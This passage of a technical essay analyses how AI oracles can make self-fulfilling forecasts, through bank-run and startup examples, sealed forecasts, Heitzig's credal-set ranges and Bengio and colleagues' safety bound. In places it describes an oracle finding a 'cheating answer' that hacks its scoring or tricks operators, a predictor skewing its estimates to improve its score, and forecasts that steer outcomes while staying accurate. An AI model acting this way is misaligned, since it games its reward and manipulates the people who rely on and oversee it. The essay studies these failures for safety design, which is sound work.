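The forecasts to hide have to be drawn at random. If editors hide only the forecasts they consider unimportant, the model learns what happens in quiet weeks, and its answers about a crisis will have little data to support them.

Somebody must also be able to check a hidden answer against what happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors try the treatment only when the oracle recommends it, nobody will try it when the answer stays hidden, and the automatic system will have no result to score the answer against. The operators have to commit to testing the treatment on those occasions without knowing the oracle's answer.

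Training is slow when forecasts are rarely sealed, because the model learns only from the sealed ones. If the draw seals 1% of them, the operators need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. They also go without an answer to those 1,000 questions, sometimes when they badly need one. Rubi and Johannes count both the expense and the lost training information as drawbacks.

Historical data can't settle what the model will predict once people read its forecasts, though such data would be much cheaper and the model's forecasts had no influence on it. The model might continue to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, or it might predict what will actually happen, including the forecast's own influence. Both possibilities fit the historical data equally well. Sealed training can distinguish between them because it uses current questions, in a world where people normally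 do read the forecasts.

### Four designs in one simulation

Armstrong later compared the sealed design with three others in a simpler simulation. The oracle announces a number between −5 and 5, the outcome depends on the announcement and on chance, and the loss is the squared error. Two forecasts are self-consistent. The one at 4 is stable, but outcomes there vary so much that the average loss is 16. The one at −2 is unstable and has an average loss of 1. Armstrong also included an answer near 2.5 that produces no loss, to represent a message that hacks the scoring system or tricks the operators.

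| Design | How it sets its forecast | Final forecast | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | Averages all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Few permitted answers | Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Many permitted answers | Tries 101 values and keeps the best | 2.5 | 0, by cheating |
| Sealed forecast | Averages outcomes from hidden turns only | 1 | Not comparable |

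The design that ignores its own influence is a gradual form of re-forecasting. It avoids the cheating answer but ends with the highest losses, because the reactions to its forecasts determine where it settles. Once its forecast has fallen low enough, the outcomes fall even faster, and it stops only at the lower limit. The two designs that account for their influence differ only in how many answers they may give. The oracle finds the cheating answer every time when it has 101 answers to choose from, but can't when it has 11, because the shorter list excludes it. It still chooses from that list by its score.

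In the sealed design, the oracle's forecast is hidden and replaced with a 0 on one turn in ten, and the oracle is scored only on those turns. The average outcome after a 0 is 1, so the oracle learns to forecast 1. It cannot gain by cheating, because its message is never sent on a turn that counts. On the other turns, announcing 1 leads to an average outcome of 2. Apart from the randomness of the outcomes, the oracle's error on hidden turns approaches zero, but this error is for a different task than the losses in the other rows. Armstrong chose the curve to bring out these behaviors, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often they would occur elsewhere.

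### Repeated questions and other predictors

Even when one answer is hidden, people may get another and act on it. If the newspaper's forecast stays hidden on the day of a banking scare, the editors will want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is sealed, since the first oracle may predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

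On the bank curve, this leak turns sealed forecasting back into re-forecasting. Suppose the editors have one backup oracle and print its answer whenever the main oracle's answer stays hidden. The backup's sealed forecast is 30%. If the main oracle's answer stays hidden, depositors will almost certainly read 30%, so the main oracle forecasts 24.6%. With two backups, it forecasts about 19.5%, and with six, about 10.5%. If the editors would keep asking new oracles until they had an answer they could print, there would be no last oracle whose answer was simply the silent baseline, and all three self-consistent forecasts would be possible again.

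Rubi and Johannes point out that rephrasing the question has the same effect. Asking a different question with a related answer can have it too. If depositors see a published forecast that the bank's shares will collapse, they learn much of what they would have learned from the hidden forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a single draw to cover many questions, with the reward equal to the sum of their scores. The operators could therefore hide every related answer at once, although they would have to judge which ones are related.

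They can't do this for predictors that belong to somebody else. In the example of OpenAI and DeepMind forecasting semiconductor prices, each company's oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people read the other's. Suppose two newspapers forecast the bank run in this way, and depositors react to whichever forecast they can see. The first newspaper forecasts f of the second's answer, and the second forecasts f of the first's. Both conditions hold only if the two answers are the same and equal to 10%, 60% or 90%. The two newspapers therefore make a self-fulfilling forecast together, even though each follows the sealed design correctly.

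The two newspapers could agree to score their oracles only when both answers stay hidden. If each hid 1% of its answers independently, this would happen once in 10,000 questions, so they would do better to use a single random draw to decide when both hide their answers. Competing companies may not agree to that, and the arrangement would have to include every other influential forecaster.

Rubi and Johannes also consider asking the oracle what would happen in a world where it didn't exist. People in that world would have the same reasons to build one, so the oracle might end up predicting the answers of its replacement. Ruling out all oracles would prevent this but limit what the forecasts could cover. A forecast about a world without AI systems might contain useful alignment research, but it wouldn't contain good policies for delaying the development of advanced AI. It is also hard to say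 what such a world should exclude, since people's own predictions can be self-fulfilling, as in asset bubbles. And nobody knows how to train an oracle to answer this kind of question, because developers can't remove every oracle from the world at random the way they can hide an answer.

### Assuming that a simpler forecast was announced

People who don't receive a forecast look for another one. Rubi and Johannes therefore suggest having the predictor forecast what would happen if a simpler predictor, with a fixed set of probabilities, had answered in its place. Only one forecast is correct, because the simpler predictor doesn't react to anything the main one does. The imagined world also stays close to the real one, since people in both receive a forecast.

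This amounts to one round of re-forecasting, with the stand-in's answer as the starting value. If the stand-in forecasts 20%, the main predictor forecasts 15.8%, and printing that leads to a 12.9% chance of a run. If it forecasts 80%, the main predictor forecasts 82.1%, and printing that leads to a chance of about 84%. The choice of stand-in therefore matters almost as much as a direct choice between the calm and the alarming forecast. Rubi and Johannes don't specify what the stand-in should be, but they warn that letting the main predictor influence that choice would be risky. They think naming a particular model could be quite easy, which would at least let others inspect it before the first forecast.

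Developers could train this variant much as Armstrong trained the sealed oracle in the simulation, where a 0 replaced the forecast on hidden turns. The newspaper would print the stand-in's number on random occasions, and only those occasions would count in training. Depositors must not be able to tell when the number is the stand-in's, or they would react to it differently than to the main predictor's. The newspaper would therefore have to publish crude forecasts under its usual name, sometimes during a crisis, while withholding better ones.

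### Once somebody reads the answer

Heitzig rejects the question that a sealed forecast answers, which is how likely an event is if the person asking never learns the answer. That person knows the condition will be false as soon as they read the forecast. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the forecast describes a situation that no longer holds. Better training wouldn't help, because even a perfect sealed forecast has this problem.

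The objection is strongest when the reader's own reaction matters most, as with the founder who wants to know whether to keep working. It is weaker for a regulator who wants to know how fragile a bank is before deciding whether to say anything, because "30% if we stay silent" is the forecast the regulator needs. The regulator could also use the sealed forecast as the starting value for re-forecasting. In the bank example, re-forecasting from 30% leads to 10%, and no official has to pick the starting value because the state of the bank determines it. But re-forecasting requires honest forecasts of what would follow each announcement, and sealed training rewards only forecasts of what would happen if the regulator said nothing.

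For some questions, reading the answer doesn't make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer when nobody reads it is still the best when people do. Suppose the newspaper says only whether a run is more likely than not. The sealed answer is no, and if depositors react to it as they would to a forecast of 30%, the chance of a run falls to 24.6% and the answer is still no. The traffic service's question fails this test because a road reported as empty stays empty only if drivers don't hear the report.

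## Reporting a range instead of one forecast

A sealed forecast has one correct answer because nobody reads it, and Heitzig looks for a way to make that true of forecasts people do read. In his proposal, the oracle reports a credal set, meaning a set of probabilities such as "between 10% and 30%", and a rule written in advance determines which set. He accepts forecasts that change events, since people consult an oracle to act on its answer, but he worries that a model that picks among several correct forecasts could learn to use that freedom to steer events.

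For any set C of probabilities, let f(C) be the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes C. A set with one member is an ordinary forecast, so f({0.3}) is still 24.6%. The empty set ∅ stands for publishing nothing, so f(∅) is the baseline of 30%.

### Why the simple condition fails

A published set C must at least contain the probability f(C) that results from publishing it, which can be written f(C) ∈ C. The whole interval from 0 to 1 satisfies this whatever people do, but it gives them no information. Requiring the smallest set that satisfies the condition doesn't fix this, because there is no smallest set in the bank example. The sets {0.1}, {0.6} and {0.9} each satisfy the condition, and none of them contains another. The only set contained in all three is the empty set, which fails because publishing nothing leads to a 30% chance of a run, and 0.3 is not in the empty set. Somebody would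 still have to choose among the three, which reporting a range was supposed to make unnecessary.

Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition, strong self-consistency:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A set of probabilities is strongly self-consistent if it contains every probability that would result from publishing all of it, any part of it, or nothing, and no others.

Every strongly self-consistent set contains the silent baseline, because publishing nothing counts as a partial announcement. The forecast {0.1} therefore no longer qualifies on its own. The whole interval from 0 to 1 usually doesn't qualify either, because people's reactions would have to be able to produce every probability in it. If the announcement has no effect on the event, the only set that qualifies contains just the true probability, so the oracle gives an ordinary forecast.

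The regulator whose rescues make every single-number forecast wrong illustrates the condition. Suppose the chance of a run is 80% if nobody publishes a forecast, just as it is after a low forecast. The set must then contain 80%. Publishing 80% leads to 10%, so the set must also contain 10%. Publishing 10% leads back to 80%, which is already in the set. If the newspaper publishes both numbers, the chance is 10% if the regulator goes by the higher one and 80% if the regulator goes by the lower one, so the possible chances exactly match the published set {10%, 80%}.

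### Why a smallest set always exists

For a set C of probabilities, let F(C) be the set of probabilities that could result from publishing C, part of C, or nothing. C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. Adding members to C never removes a possible announcement, so it never removes a probability from F(C). This makes F order-preserving however people react, even if their reactions are discontinuous.

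The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that F(C) = C has a least and a greatest solution when F is an order-preserving function on a complete lattice. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. For sets ordered by inclusion, these bounds are the intersection and the union.

To prove that a least solution exists, call a set C self-contained if F(C) lies inside C, so that no partial announcement leads outside it. The whole interval is one such set. Let L be the intersection of all self-contained sets. For each self-contained set C, L lies inside C, so F(L) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. F(L) therefore lies inside L, which makes L self-contained. Applying F again shows that F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), so F(L) is self-contained too. Since L lies inside every self-contained set, it lies inside F(L), and the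 two are equal. Any other strongly self-consistent set is also self-contained, so it contains L.

Economists have long used the same theorem for games in which players' actions reinforce one another. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) explains that such games have a largest and a smallest equilibrium. If a newspaper applied this idea to numbers instead of sets, its choice of forecast would depend on how it phrased the question. Always printing the lowest self-consistent forecast would give a 10% chance of a run. But if the newspaper asked for the chance that the bank escapes a run, the three forecasts would be 10%, 40% and 90%, and the lowest would mean a 90% chance of a run. Ordering sets by inclusion avoids this, because rephrasing the question doesn't change which sets contain which.

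### Building the set from nothing

The least set can be built in stages, starting from the empty set. Suppose depositors who read several numbers react to their average. Publishing nothing leads to 30%, so the first stage is {30%}. Publishing 30% leads to 24.6%, so the second stage is {30%, 24.6%}. The third stage adds 19.5%, the reaction to 24.6% alone, and 22%, the reaction to both numbers. Each stage requires checking every subset of the previous one, because any subset may produce a reaction that no other subset does. The set can therefore grow to as many as 16 numbers at the fourth stage and 65,536 at the fifth.

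The theorem guarantees that a least set exists but not that these stages reach it, as *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) also points out. Suppose the baseline is 70% and depositors react to the highest number they read. The stages then add 71.8%, 73.8%, 75.9% and so on, approaching 90% without reaching it. If the newspaper could publish all these numbers at once, depositors would react as if they had read 90%, and the chance of a run would be 90%, which isn't in the set.

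Heitzig's remedy is to allow only closed sets, which include every number that their members approach. If small changes in the announcement cause only small changes in the reaction, the stages then converge to the smallest closed set. If reactions can jump, even infinitely many stages may not be enough, in which case the construction has to continue from their limit.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

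Heitzig suggests allowing only intervals, because a set with gaps is awkward to print and hard to compute. Even if the newspaper used only whole percentages, there would be about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets to consider, but only 5,151 intervals. The condition changes slightly, and the answer must now be the shortest interval that contains the baseline and every reaction to any interval inside it.

Under two assumptions, the least interval runs from the silent baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by re-forecasting from that baseline. The first assumption is that the reaction to a single forecast has no jumps and never falls as the forecast rises. The second, which Heitzig calls no-overshoot, is that the reaction to a range always lies between the weakest and strongest reactions to single numbers in it.

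| Stage | Baseline 30% | Baseline 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 24.6% to 30% | 70% to 71.8% |
| 3 | 19.5% to 30% | 70% to 73.8% |
| 4 | 15.5% to 30% | 70% to 75.9% |
| Limit | 10% to 30% | 70% to 90% |

Under the two assumptions, only the ends of the interval matter. In the left column, ordinary re-forecasting moves the lower end down to 10%. The upper end stays at 30% because publishing 30% leads to a lower number and the range must still include the baseline. A program can therefore find the answer with one question per stage, without testing any ranges.

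Oesterheld and colleagues describe the bank's curve as monotonic, which is almost true. It falls by roughly a hundredth of a percentage point until about 0.7%, then rises. These two ranges never go below 10%, so the dip doesn't affect them.

Heitzig's own objection to sealed forecasts can also be made against including the baseline in the range. Once the newspaper has published "10% to 30%", the chance of a run lies between 10% and 24.6%, because those are the reactions to the two ends. The range extends above 24.6% only because it includes what would have happened if the newspaper had published nothing, and readers of the range know that it did publish.

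The range is as sensitive to the baseline as re-forecasting is. A baseline of 59% gives a range of 10% to 59%, while a baseline of 61% gives 61% to 90%, so the two ranges don't overlap. Heitzig shows that if the range instead extends to the nearest stable forecast, it may not be self-consistent. With a baseline of 55%, the nearest stable forecast is 90%, so the range would be 55% to 90%, but publishing 55% leads to about 53.8%, which is outside that range.

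### When the range itself alarms people

The no-overshoot assumption allows depositors to be pessimistic. If they treat "10% to 30%" as 30%, the chance of a run is 24.6%, which is within the limits. The assumption fails if not knowing the exact risk frightens them more than a forecast of 30% would.

*Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2023) gives some reason to expect this. In one of its examples, people decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and staying out pays nothing. The project succeeds only if conditions are good and more than two thirds of the people invest. The probability of good conditions is one half. Each person gets a private signal about the conditions, but nobody knows how reliable the signals are, and everyone assumes the worst case.

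The worst case for someone with a bad signal is that signals are perfectly reliable, so conditions are certainly bad. The worst case for someone with a good signal is that signals are worthless, so half of the others have received bad ones and will stay out. Nobody invests, because people don't know how reliable the signals are. If they knew the reliability, whatever it was, there would be an equilibrium in which at least some of them invested.

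In Ui's model, ambiguity pushes people towards whichever action has a guaranteed payoff. When the quality of their information is more ambiguous, creditors are therefore more likely to refuse to renew a loan, while speculators are less likely to attack a currency. Depositors who withdraw in time also get a guaranteed payoff, so a vague forecast might make a bank run more likely. The comparison is indirect, since Ui studies private signals of unknown quality rather than published ranges.

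Even a moderate dislike of ambiguity could make the bank's range much wider. Suppose depositors react to the highest number in a range, and each point of width adds k points to the chance of a run. Publishing "10% to 30%" then leads to a chance of 24.6% plus 20k points. If k is 0.27 or less, this is at most 30% and the range stays as it was. If k is any larger, the upper end has to rise, but raising it makes a run more likely still, so it has to keep rising until it reaches 100%. The least interval is then 10% to 100%, and publishing it makes a run certain. This range meets every formal requirement, since it includes 100%, but a single forecast of 10% would have been just as correct and would have led to about ten runs at a hundred such banks instead of a hundred.

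### The startup founder

Heitzig's startup founder has a reaction of this kind, though a milder one. If she hears a range, she reacts to its midpoint, but the uncertainty pulls her back towards the baseline of 40%. With m as the midpoint and w as the width,

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) f({m}) + 0.6w × 0.4.

A forecast of 40% lowers her chance of success to about 31%, and a forecast of 31% lowers it to about 23%. If she hears both numbers, her chance is about 27%. Heitzig continued this process on a fine grid. The least set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points such as 27%, 31% and 40%. A finer grid produces more gaps. The set contains 10% but not the other two self-consistent forecasts, 80% and 90%, which re-forecasting from the baseline doesn't reach. Allowing only intervals fills the gaps and gives 10% to 40%, which still excludes 80% and 90%.

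Heitzig also defines an even-handed version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. Silence leads to the baseline, and each self-consistent forecast leads to itself, so applying F to these members keeps them all and can only add others. The same theorem therefore applies to the sets that contain them all, which guarantees that this smallest set exists.

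For the founder, the even-handed set runs from 10% to 90%. If she reads it, her chance of success is about 41%, nearly the same as if she had read nothing. She learns that a forecast of 90% would have come true, but the oracle hasn't given her that forecast.

The program has to find every self-consistent forecast before it can construct the even-handed set, so it faces the same difficulty as a program that lists them for people to choose from. If the search for the bank's forecasts found 10% and 60% but missed 90%, the range would be 10% to 60%. This range would pass every test and show no sign that a forecast was missing.

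### Larger questions and finite computation

The construction also works for questions with several outcomes, where the answer is a region of possible distributions instead of an interval. Heitzig works out the case where people react linearly to the center of the reported region. If he allows only convex regions (those without dents or holes), the answer is the smallest one that contains every successive re-forecast from the baseline. This region has a finite number of corners if the forecasts spiral around the equilibrium as they settle, but it can be a thin sliver with infinitely many corners if they approach from one side.

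The same result applies to yes-or-no questions in which people react against the forecast. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 60% if no forecast appears and 0.8 − 0.5p after a forecast of p. The only self-consistent forecast is about 53%, so nobody needs to choose between forecasts. The range is still 50% to 60%, because it has to include both the 60% baseline and the 50% chance that would follow a forecast of 60%.

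A computer needs a finite number of possible answers, so for a single probability it can use intervals whose ends are whole percentages, rounding each new lower end down and each new upper end up. Starting from the bank's baseline of 30%, the lower end moves to 24%, 19%, 15% and 12%, then stops at 10%.

For a question about d probabilities, Heitzig allows only shapes whose faces are each perpendicular to a direction given by whole numbers between −k and k, at a position that is a multiple of 1/k. He restricts the faces rather than the corners because he wants the family to contain every overlap between its shapes, and two shapes with corners on a grid can overlap in a third whose corners are off it. There are finitely many shapes in his family, and every convex region lies inside one that extends at most 3d/k beyond it. An error of at most one percentage point therefore requires k = 300 for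 one probability and k = 3,000 for ten. The ten-bank version would have about 6 × 10³⁷ face directions, so the general method is far from practical. The program also still has to find the most extreme reaction to any smaller shape at every stage.

The computed answer always contains the exact one, so it is never too narrow. Heitzig also proves that the computed answer's members and the reactions to its parts match to within the same 3d/k. This limits how far the answer can be from reproducing itself, but not how far it can be from the exact answer. Suppose the bank's unstable forecast were 60.5% and its baseline 60.7%. The exact range would be 60.7% to 90%. Rounding outwards to whole percentages would start the computation with 60% to 61%, which lies on both sides of the unstable forecast. The lower end would then fall to 10% and the upper end would rise to 90%, so a rounding error of less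 than a point would more than double the width of the answer.

All of this assumes that somebody can work out how people would react. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study programs that learn from data to predict sets of outcomes (such as "run" or "no run"). Their method, conformal prediction, uses held-out cases to make each set large enough to include the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%. They ask whether this guarantee can hold once a repeatedly retrained model settles. That depends on L, the most that the outcomes can shift per unit of change in the model. If L is below 1, the guarantee is possible, but the data required grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². An L of 0.5 requires four times as much data as a question without feedback, and an L of 0.9 requires a hundred times as much.

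If L is 1 or more, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee this frequency in every such environment without sometimes listing every possible outcome. The proof compares two worlds, one where the true probability is always slightly above the forecast until it nears 1, and one where it is always slightly below until it nears 0. The two worlds produce almost the same data, but retraining ends at opposite extremes. This result applies to the bank's curve, which has a maximum slope of about 1.245, and to any other smooth curve with several self-consistent forecasts. The general guarantee is therefore unavailable for the questions that need a range, although a particular bank may still be easy to learn about.

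### What remains to be chosen

Heitzig's least-set rule has no other settings once the designer has fixed the family of allowed sets. The rule is deterministic, treats a run and no run alike, and doesn't refer to anybody's goals. He offers it as a tie-break for the design of Bengio and colleagues, which requires explicit, audited criteria. However, their Scaffold releases one forecast, while his rule produces a set.

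The rule also simplifies training. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) discusses several proofs that no scoring rule of the usual kind can give a forecaster a strict incentive to report a set of beliefs honestly. It shows that a score can provide this incentive if the reader first tells the forecaster how likely she is to use each of various methods for turning the set into a decision. Heitzig doesn't need this, because his model never reports a set. It predicts one probability for each hypothetical announcement, including many that nobody will make, and ordinary code assembles the range. An ordinary proper score therefore works, provided that training never rewards the model for which range the code produces.

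This removes the explicit choice from the model but leaves several choices to the designer. One is the family of allowed sets, as the founder's gaps showed. Another is whether to report the least set or the even-handed one, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision and leaves open. The designer could also start from the whole interval and remove what can't happen, instead of building up from silence. No single forecast can make the chance of a run at the bank lower than about 8.1% or higher than 94.6%. Depositors who know this can narrow the limits to 9.3% and 92.6%, and further rounds of this reasoning lead to 10% and 90%, whereas building up from silence gives 10% to 30%. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni (2009), in *Expectational coordination in simple economic contexts*, study sets of outcomes that are consistent with people reasoning about one another's expectations in this way, and prove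 that these sets have no gaps.

The designer also has to define the baseline. "Publishing nothing" could mean that the newspaper has never covered bank runs, or that it drops its usual forecast this week. Depositors might ignore the first and panic at the second. If the chance of a run were 30% in the first case and 70% in the second, the least range would be 10% to 30% with the first baseline and 70% to 90% with the second.

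Readers then have to turn the range into a decision. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of a bank run at 10% to 30%. Withdrawing costs a depositor $10, and a run would cost her $40 if she stays. Staying therefore costs her between $4 and $12 on average, which could be better or worse than withdrawing. Singh and colleagues point out that a reader with only a set of probabilities may be unable to rank two such options. The depositor stays if she uses the 20% midpoint and withdraws if she prepares for the worst. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several established rules for such decisions and shows with a numerical example that they can lead to different choices.

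For the bank, the result depends on both the designer's choice and the readers' rule.

| Published range | Chance of a run if depositors use the midpoint | Chance of a run if they use the highest number |
|---|---|---|
| Least, baseline 30%: 10% to 30% | 15.8% | 24.6% |
| Least, baseline 70%: 70% to 90% | 82.1% | 90% |
| Even-handed, either baseline: 10% to 90% | 47.6% | 90% |

With a baseline of 30% and cautious depositors, replacing the least range with the even-handed one would lead to about 65 more runs per hundred such banks. The designer makes this choice once, for all questions, and others can inspect it, so it is much harder to use for steering a particular event than a choice made case by case. Its effects are still foreseeable, though, especially if most banks are calm when nobody publishes anything.

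The newspaper could try to control how readers interpret the range, for example by adding "treat this as 20%". Depositors would then react as they do to a forecast of 20%, and the chance of a run would be 15.8%. The newspaper would in effect be publishing a single, incorrect forecast again.

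## Whether the choice really leaves the model

Lists, lotteries, written rules and ranges take the selection step away from the model but still rely on its estimate of the reaction function f. (Sealed forecasts need only the silent baseline.) Ordinary code searches the estimate for self-consistent forecasts, and a person, a draw or a rule then works with the results. On the bank-run curve, fairly small errors in the estimate can determine which forecast is selected. Bengio and colleagues and Heitzig both argue that separating estimation from selection leaves the model with nothing to choose, but that is true only if errors in the estimate can't determine the selection.

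### How an error changes the list

Suppose the model misjudges the chance of a run by the same amount, e, after every announcement. The search then solves f(p) + e = p instead of f(p) = p. A small error moves each self-consistent forecast by roughly

e / (1 − slope of f at that forecast).

An overestimate of one point raises the calm forecast by about 1.7 points and the alarming one by about 2.8. It lowers the unstable forecast by about 4.4 points, because the slope there is above 1.

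Larger errors remove some self-fulfilling forecasts entirely. The earlier overestimate of 5.5 points removed 10% and 60% because the curve is at most 5.4 points below the diagonal between them. Between 60% and 90%, the curve is at most 2.2 points above the diagonal, so an underestimate slightly larger than that removes both.

| Error in every estimate | Forecasts the search finds | True chance of a run if the newspaper prints the lowest |
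|---|---|---|
| −2.3 points | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| −1 point | 8.4%, 64.8%, 86.8% | 9.4% |
| None | 10%, 60%, 90% | 10% |
| +1 point | 11.8%, 55.7%, 92.5% | 10.8% |
| +5 points | 24.1%, 36.5%, 99.4% | 19.1% |
| +5.5 points | 100% | 94.6% |

These figures come from solving the equation on a made-up curve devised by Oesterheld and colleagues, who don't report them. Between the last two rows, the error differs by half a point, but the chance of a run rises from 19% to 95%. In the last row, the printed forecast would be 100% whether officials, a lottery or a written rule made the choice, because the search returns no other forecast.

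A uniform error leaves some evidence, since a newspaper that printed 100% would sometimes be wrong, but an uneven error may leave none. Suppose the model's estimates are correct for every announcement except those from 10% to 60%, where its estimated chance of a run is slightly above the printed number. The search finds only 90%, the newspaper prints it, and 90% of such banks suffer runs, as forecast. The model's estimates are never off by much more than 5.4 points, and the average error over all possible announcements is only about 1.7 points.

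A quick search is even easier to mislead. The search described earlier began by testing only five forecasts, spaced 25 points apart. If the model's answers for 25% and 50% are too high by slightly more than 5.1 and 2.4 points respectively, the code misses the calm forecast. If the answer for 75% alone is too low by slightly more than 2.2 points, the code misses the alarming one. A predictor might give such answers deliberately to improve its score, but an honest model that understands depositors poorly could give the same ones.

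### Why the error can go unnoticed

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows f and the principal doesn't. So the officials can't check the list against their own knowledge, and they can use outcomes to test only the number that the newspaper printed. Heitzig says it is an open question how to estimate f for reports that nobody makes.

In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study when records of cases, forecasts and outcomes are enough to learn how forecasts affect outcomes. They prove that if the forecaster is deterministic, so that identical cases always get the same forecast, the records alone can't identify the effect, however many there are. A model that leaves out the forecast and explains outcomes by the case alone fits the records just as well as the true explanation.

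Suppose a newspaper has always printed 90% for banks of a certain type, and 90% of them have suffered runs. One model correctly learns the curve f. Another predicts a 90% chance of a run at these banks whatever the newspaper prints. Both fit the records perfectly. But the second model's reaction function is flat, so the search finds only 90%, and the newspaper keeps printing it. If the newspaper had always printed 10%, the same mistake would have left only 10% on the list. The newspaper's past choices would then determine its future ones, even though the model has no goals and its forecasts keep coming true.

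*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines a related gap in the data, with lending as the application. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it grants them a loan. The paper shows that retraining only on observed outcomes can send the process in the wrong direction and undermine the guarantee that it settles on a stable model. A more cautious training method stays within a bounded distance of the true stable point, and in the lending experiments it performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. That bound is less reassuring in the bank example, where half a point of extra error can remove the calm forecast.

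### Training without rewards for consequences

Bengio and colleagues reply that their training does not push the model to make errors that favor a particular outcome. They train the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed set of data. The loss, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep may not depend on the effects of releasing the model's answers. If the newspaper prints a forecast and a run follows, developers may record both as data for a later model, but they may not use the run to grade the current one.

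The Predictor must then learn how people react to its forecasts without being scored on those reactions. Bengio and colleagues assume that every future event follows a mechanism that also operated in the past, so the model can learn how depositors react from their responses to earlier news. They also suggest splitting the training objective in two. One part would train the model to explain past data, and the other would train it to work out future consequences from that explanation. A stop-gradient between them would prevent predictions about consequences from altering beliefs about the past. They haven't yet analyzed whether this construction meets their formal requirement.

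Heitzig adds the condition that no gradient may run back through the fixed point on which the search settled. In the bank example, suppose developers score the printed forecast and let the training code trace how the network's estimates determined it. Near 90%, overestimating by one point raises the printed number by about 2.8 points, which makes a run more likely and easier to predict. The expected quadratic score rises by about 0.028. Near 10%, underestimating by one point raises the expected score by about 0.011. Training would therefore teach the network to exaggerate towards the nearer extreme, even though other code prints the forecast.

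Blocking the gradient removes that incentive but gives the network no information about unprinted forecasts. Rubi and Johannes are also less confident that training can produce a predictor that ignores its own influence. They consider such a predictor ideal for safety, but think it is unlikely to arise by default and say they don't know how to make it more likely.

### The safety bound

A model could still be harmful by accident, and Bengio and colleagues try to bound the chance of that. They fix a harmful event and compare two policies, releasing the answers that pass the Guardrail and releasing nothing. A Predictor is dangerous if the first policy raises the log-odds of the harm above the second by more than a set threshold. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and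 C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof averages over the bands. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous before training, and training raised the share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody can compute either quantity directly. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the reasons for expecting both to be small.

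For R_shell, the reason is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. The Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users, 10,000 in all, for the chatbot to severely harm those users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. For C_bad, the reason is that nothing in training indicates which Predictors are dangerous, so training could favor the dangerous ones only by accident.

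The bank example requires far fewer errors. By the same rule of thumb, one Predictor in 10,000 would make the two errors that hide the calm forecast from the quick search, and one in 100 would make the single error that hides the alarming one. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. A model that overestimates how nervous depositors are will probably err in the same direction on every question about every bank. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence the tiny number in the chatbot example is no guide to R_shell.

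The theorem also leaves out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger using the posterior's estimates, so it misses dangers that the posterior fails to reflect because the data were inadequate. If the newspaper has only printed 90%, for example, the prior determines much of the estimated reaction function. A Predictor that reproduces the resulting posterior exactly has zero training loss, however wrong that posterior is about depositors.

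The Guardrail can limit the damage. If the model overestimates by 5.5 points after every announcement but is roughly right about silence, it will predict that printing 100% makes a run much more likely than printing nothing. A Guardrail that counts a run as the harm would block the forecast, leaving the chance of a run at the silent baseline of 30%. That is much better than 94.6% but three times the 10% that an accurate list would have allowed. If the model also predicts that a run is almost certain when the newspaper prints nothing, printing 100% will appear to add little risk, and the Guardrail is unlikely to block it.

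In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues give a sharper bound, under which dangerous Predictors become exponentially rarer as Predictors can differ in more ways. They warn that this advantage can disappear if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss. Errors about announcements that nobody makes could easily have that little effect. The design therefore requires training to give some minimum weight to the questions the Guardrail relies on, but this helps only to the extent that the posterior's answers to those questions are correct.

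### A random walk with many correct forecasts

An artificial example from Bengio and colleagues shows that a perfect record doesn't rule out steering. A number goes up or down by 1 at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, except that this chance is kept between 1/4 and 3/4. (The inequality printed in the paper implies the reverse, but the rest of the example requires this reading.) Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore self-consistent.

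Suppose a predictor announces 3/4 when the number is below 20, 1/4 when it is above 20, and 1/2 when it is 20. The number moves towards 20 by 0.5 per step on average, so it needs about 40 steps to get there from 0. After 100 steps, it has a 96% chance of being within two of 20. If the predictor had announced 1/2 every time, the chance would have been about 3%. The forecasts are exactly right at every step in both cases.

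Steering doesn't lower the predictor's expected score either. Under the quadratic score, announcing 3/4 and announcing 1/4 both have an expected score of 0.625, the highest available, so even a very weak preference about where the number ends up could determine which one a score-maximising predictor announces. Rubi and Johannes mention a predictor that considers its influence on other predictions only to break ties. They think training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, but on this walk it would face a tie at every step.

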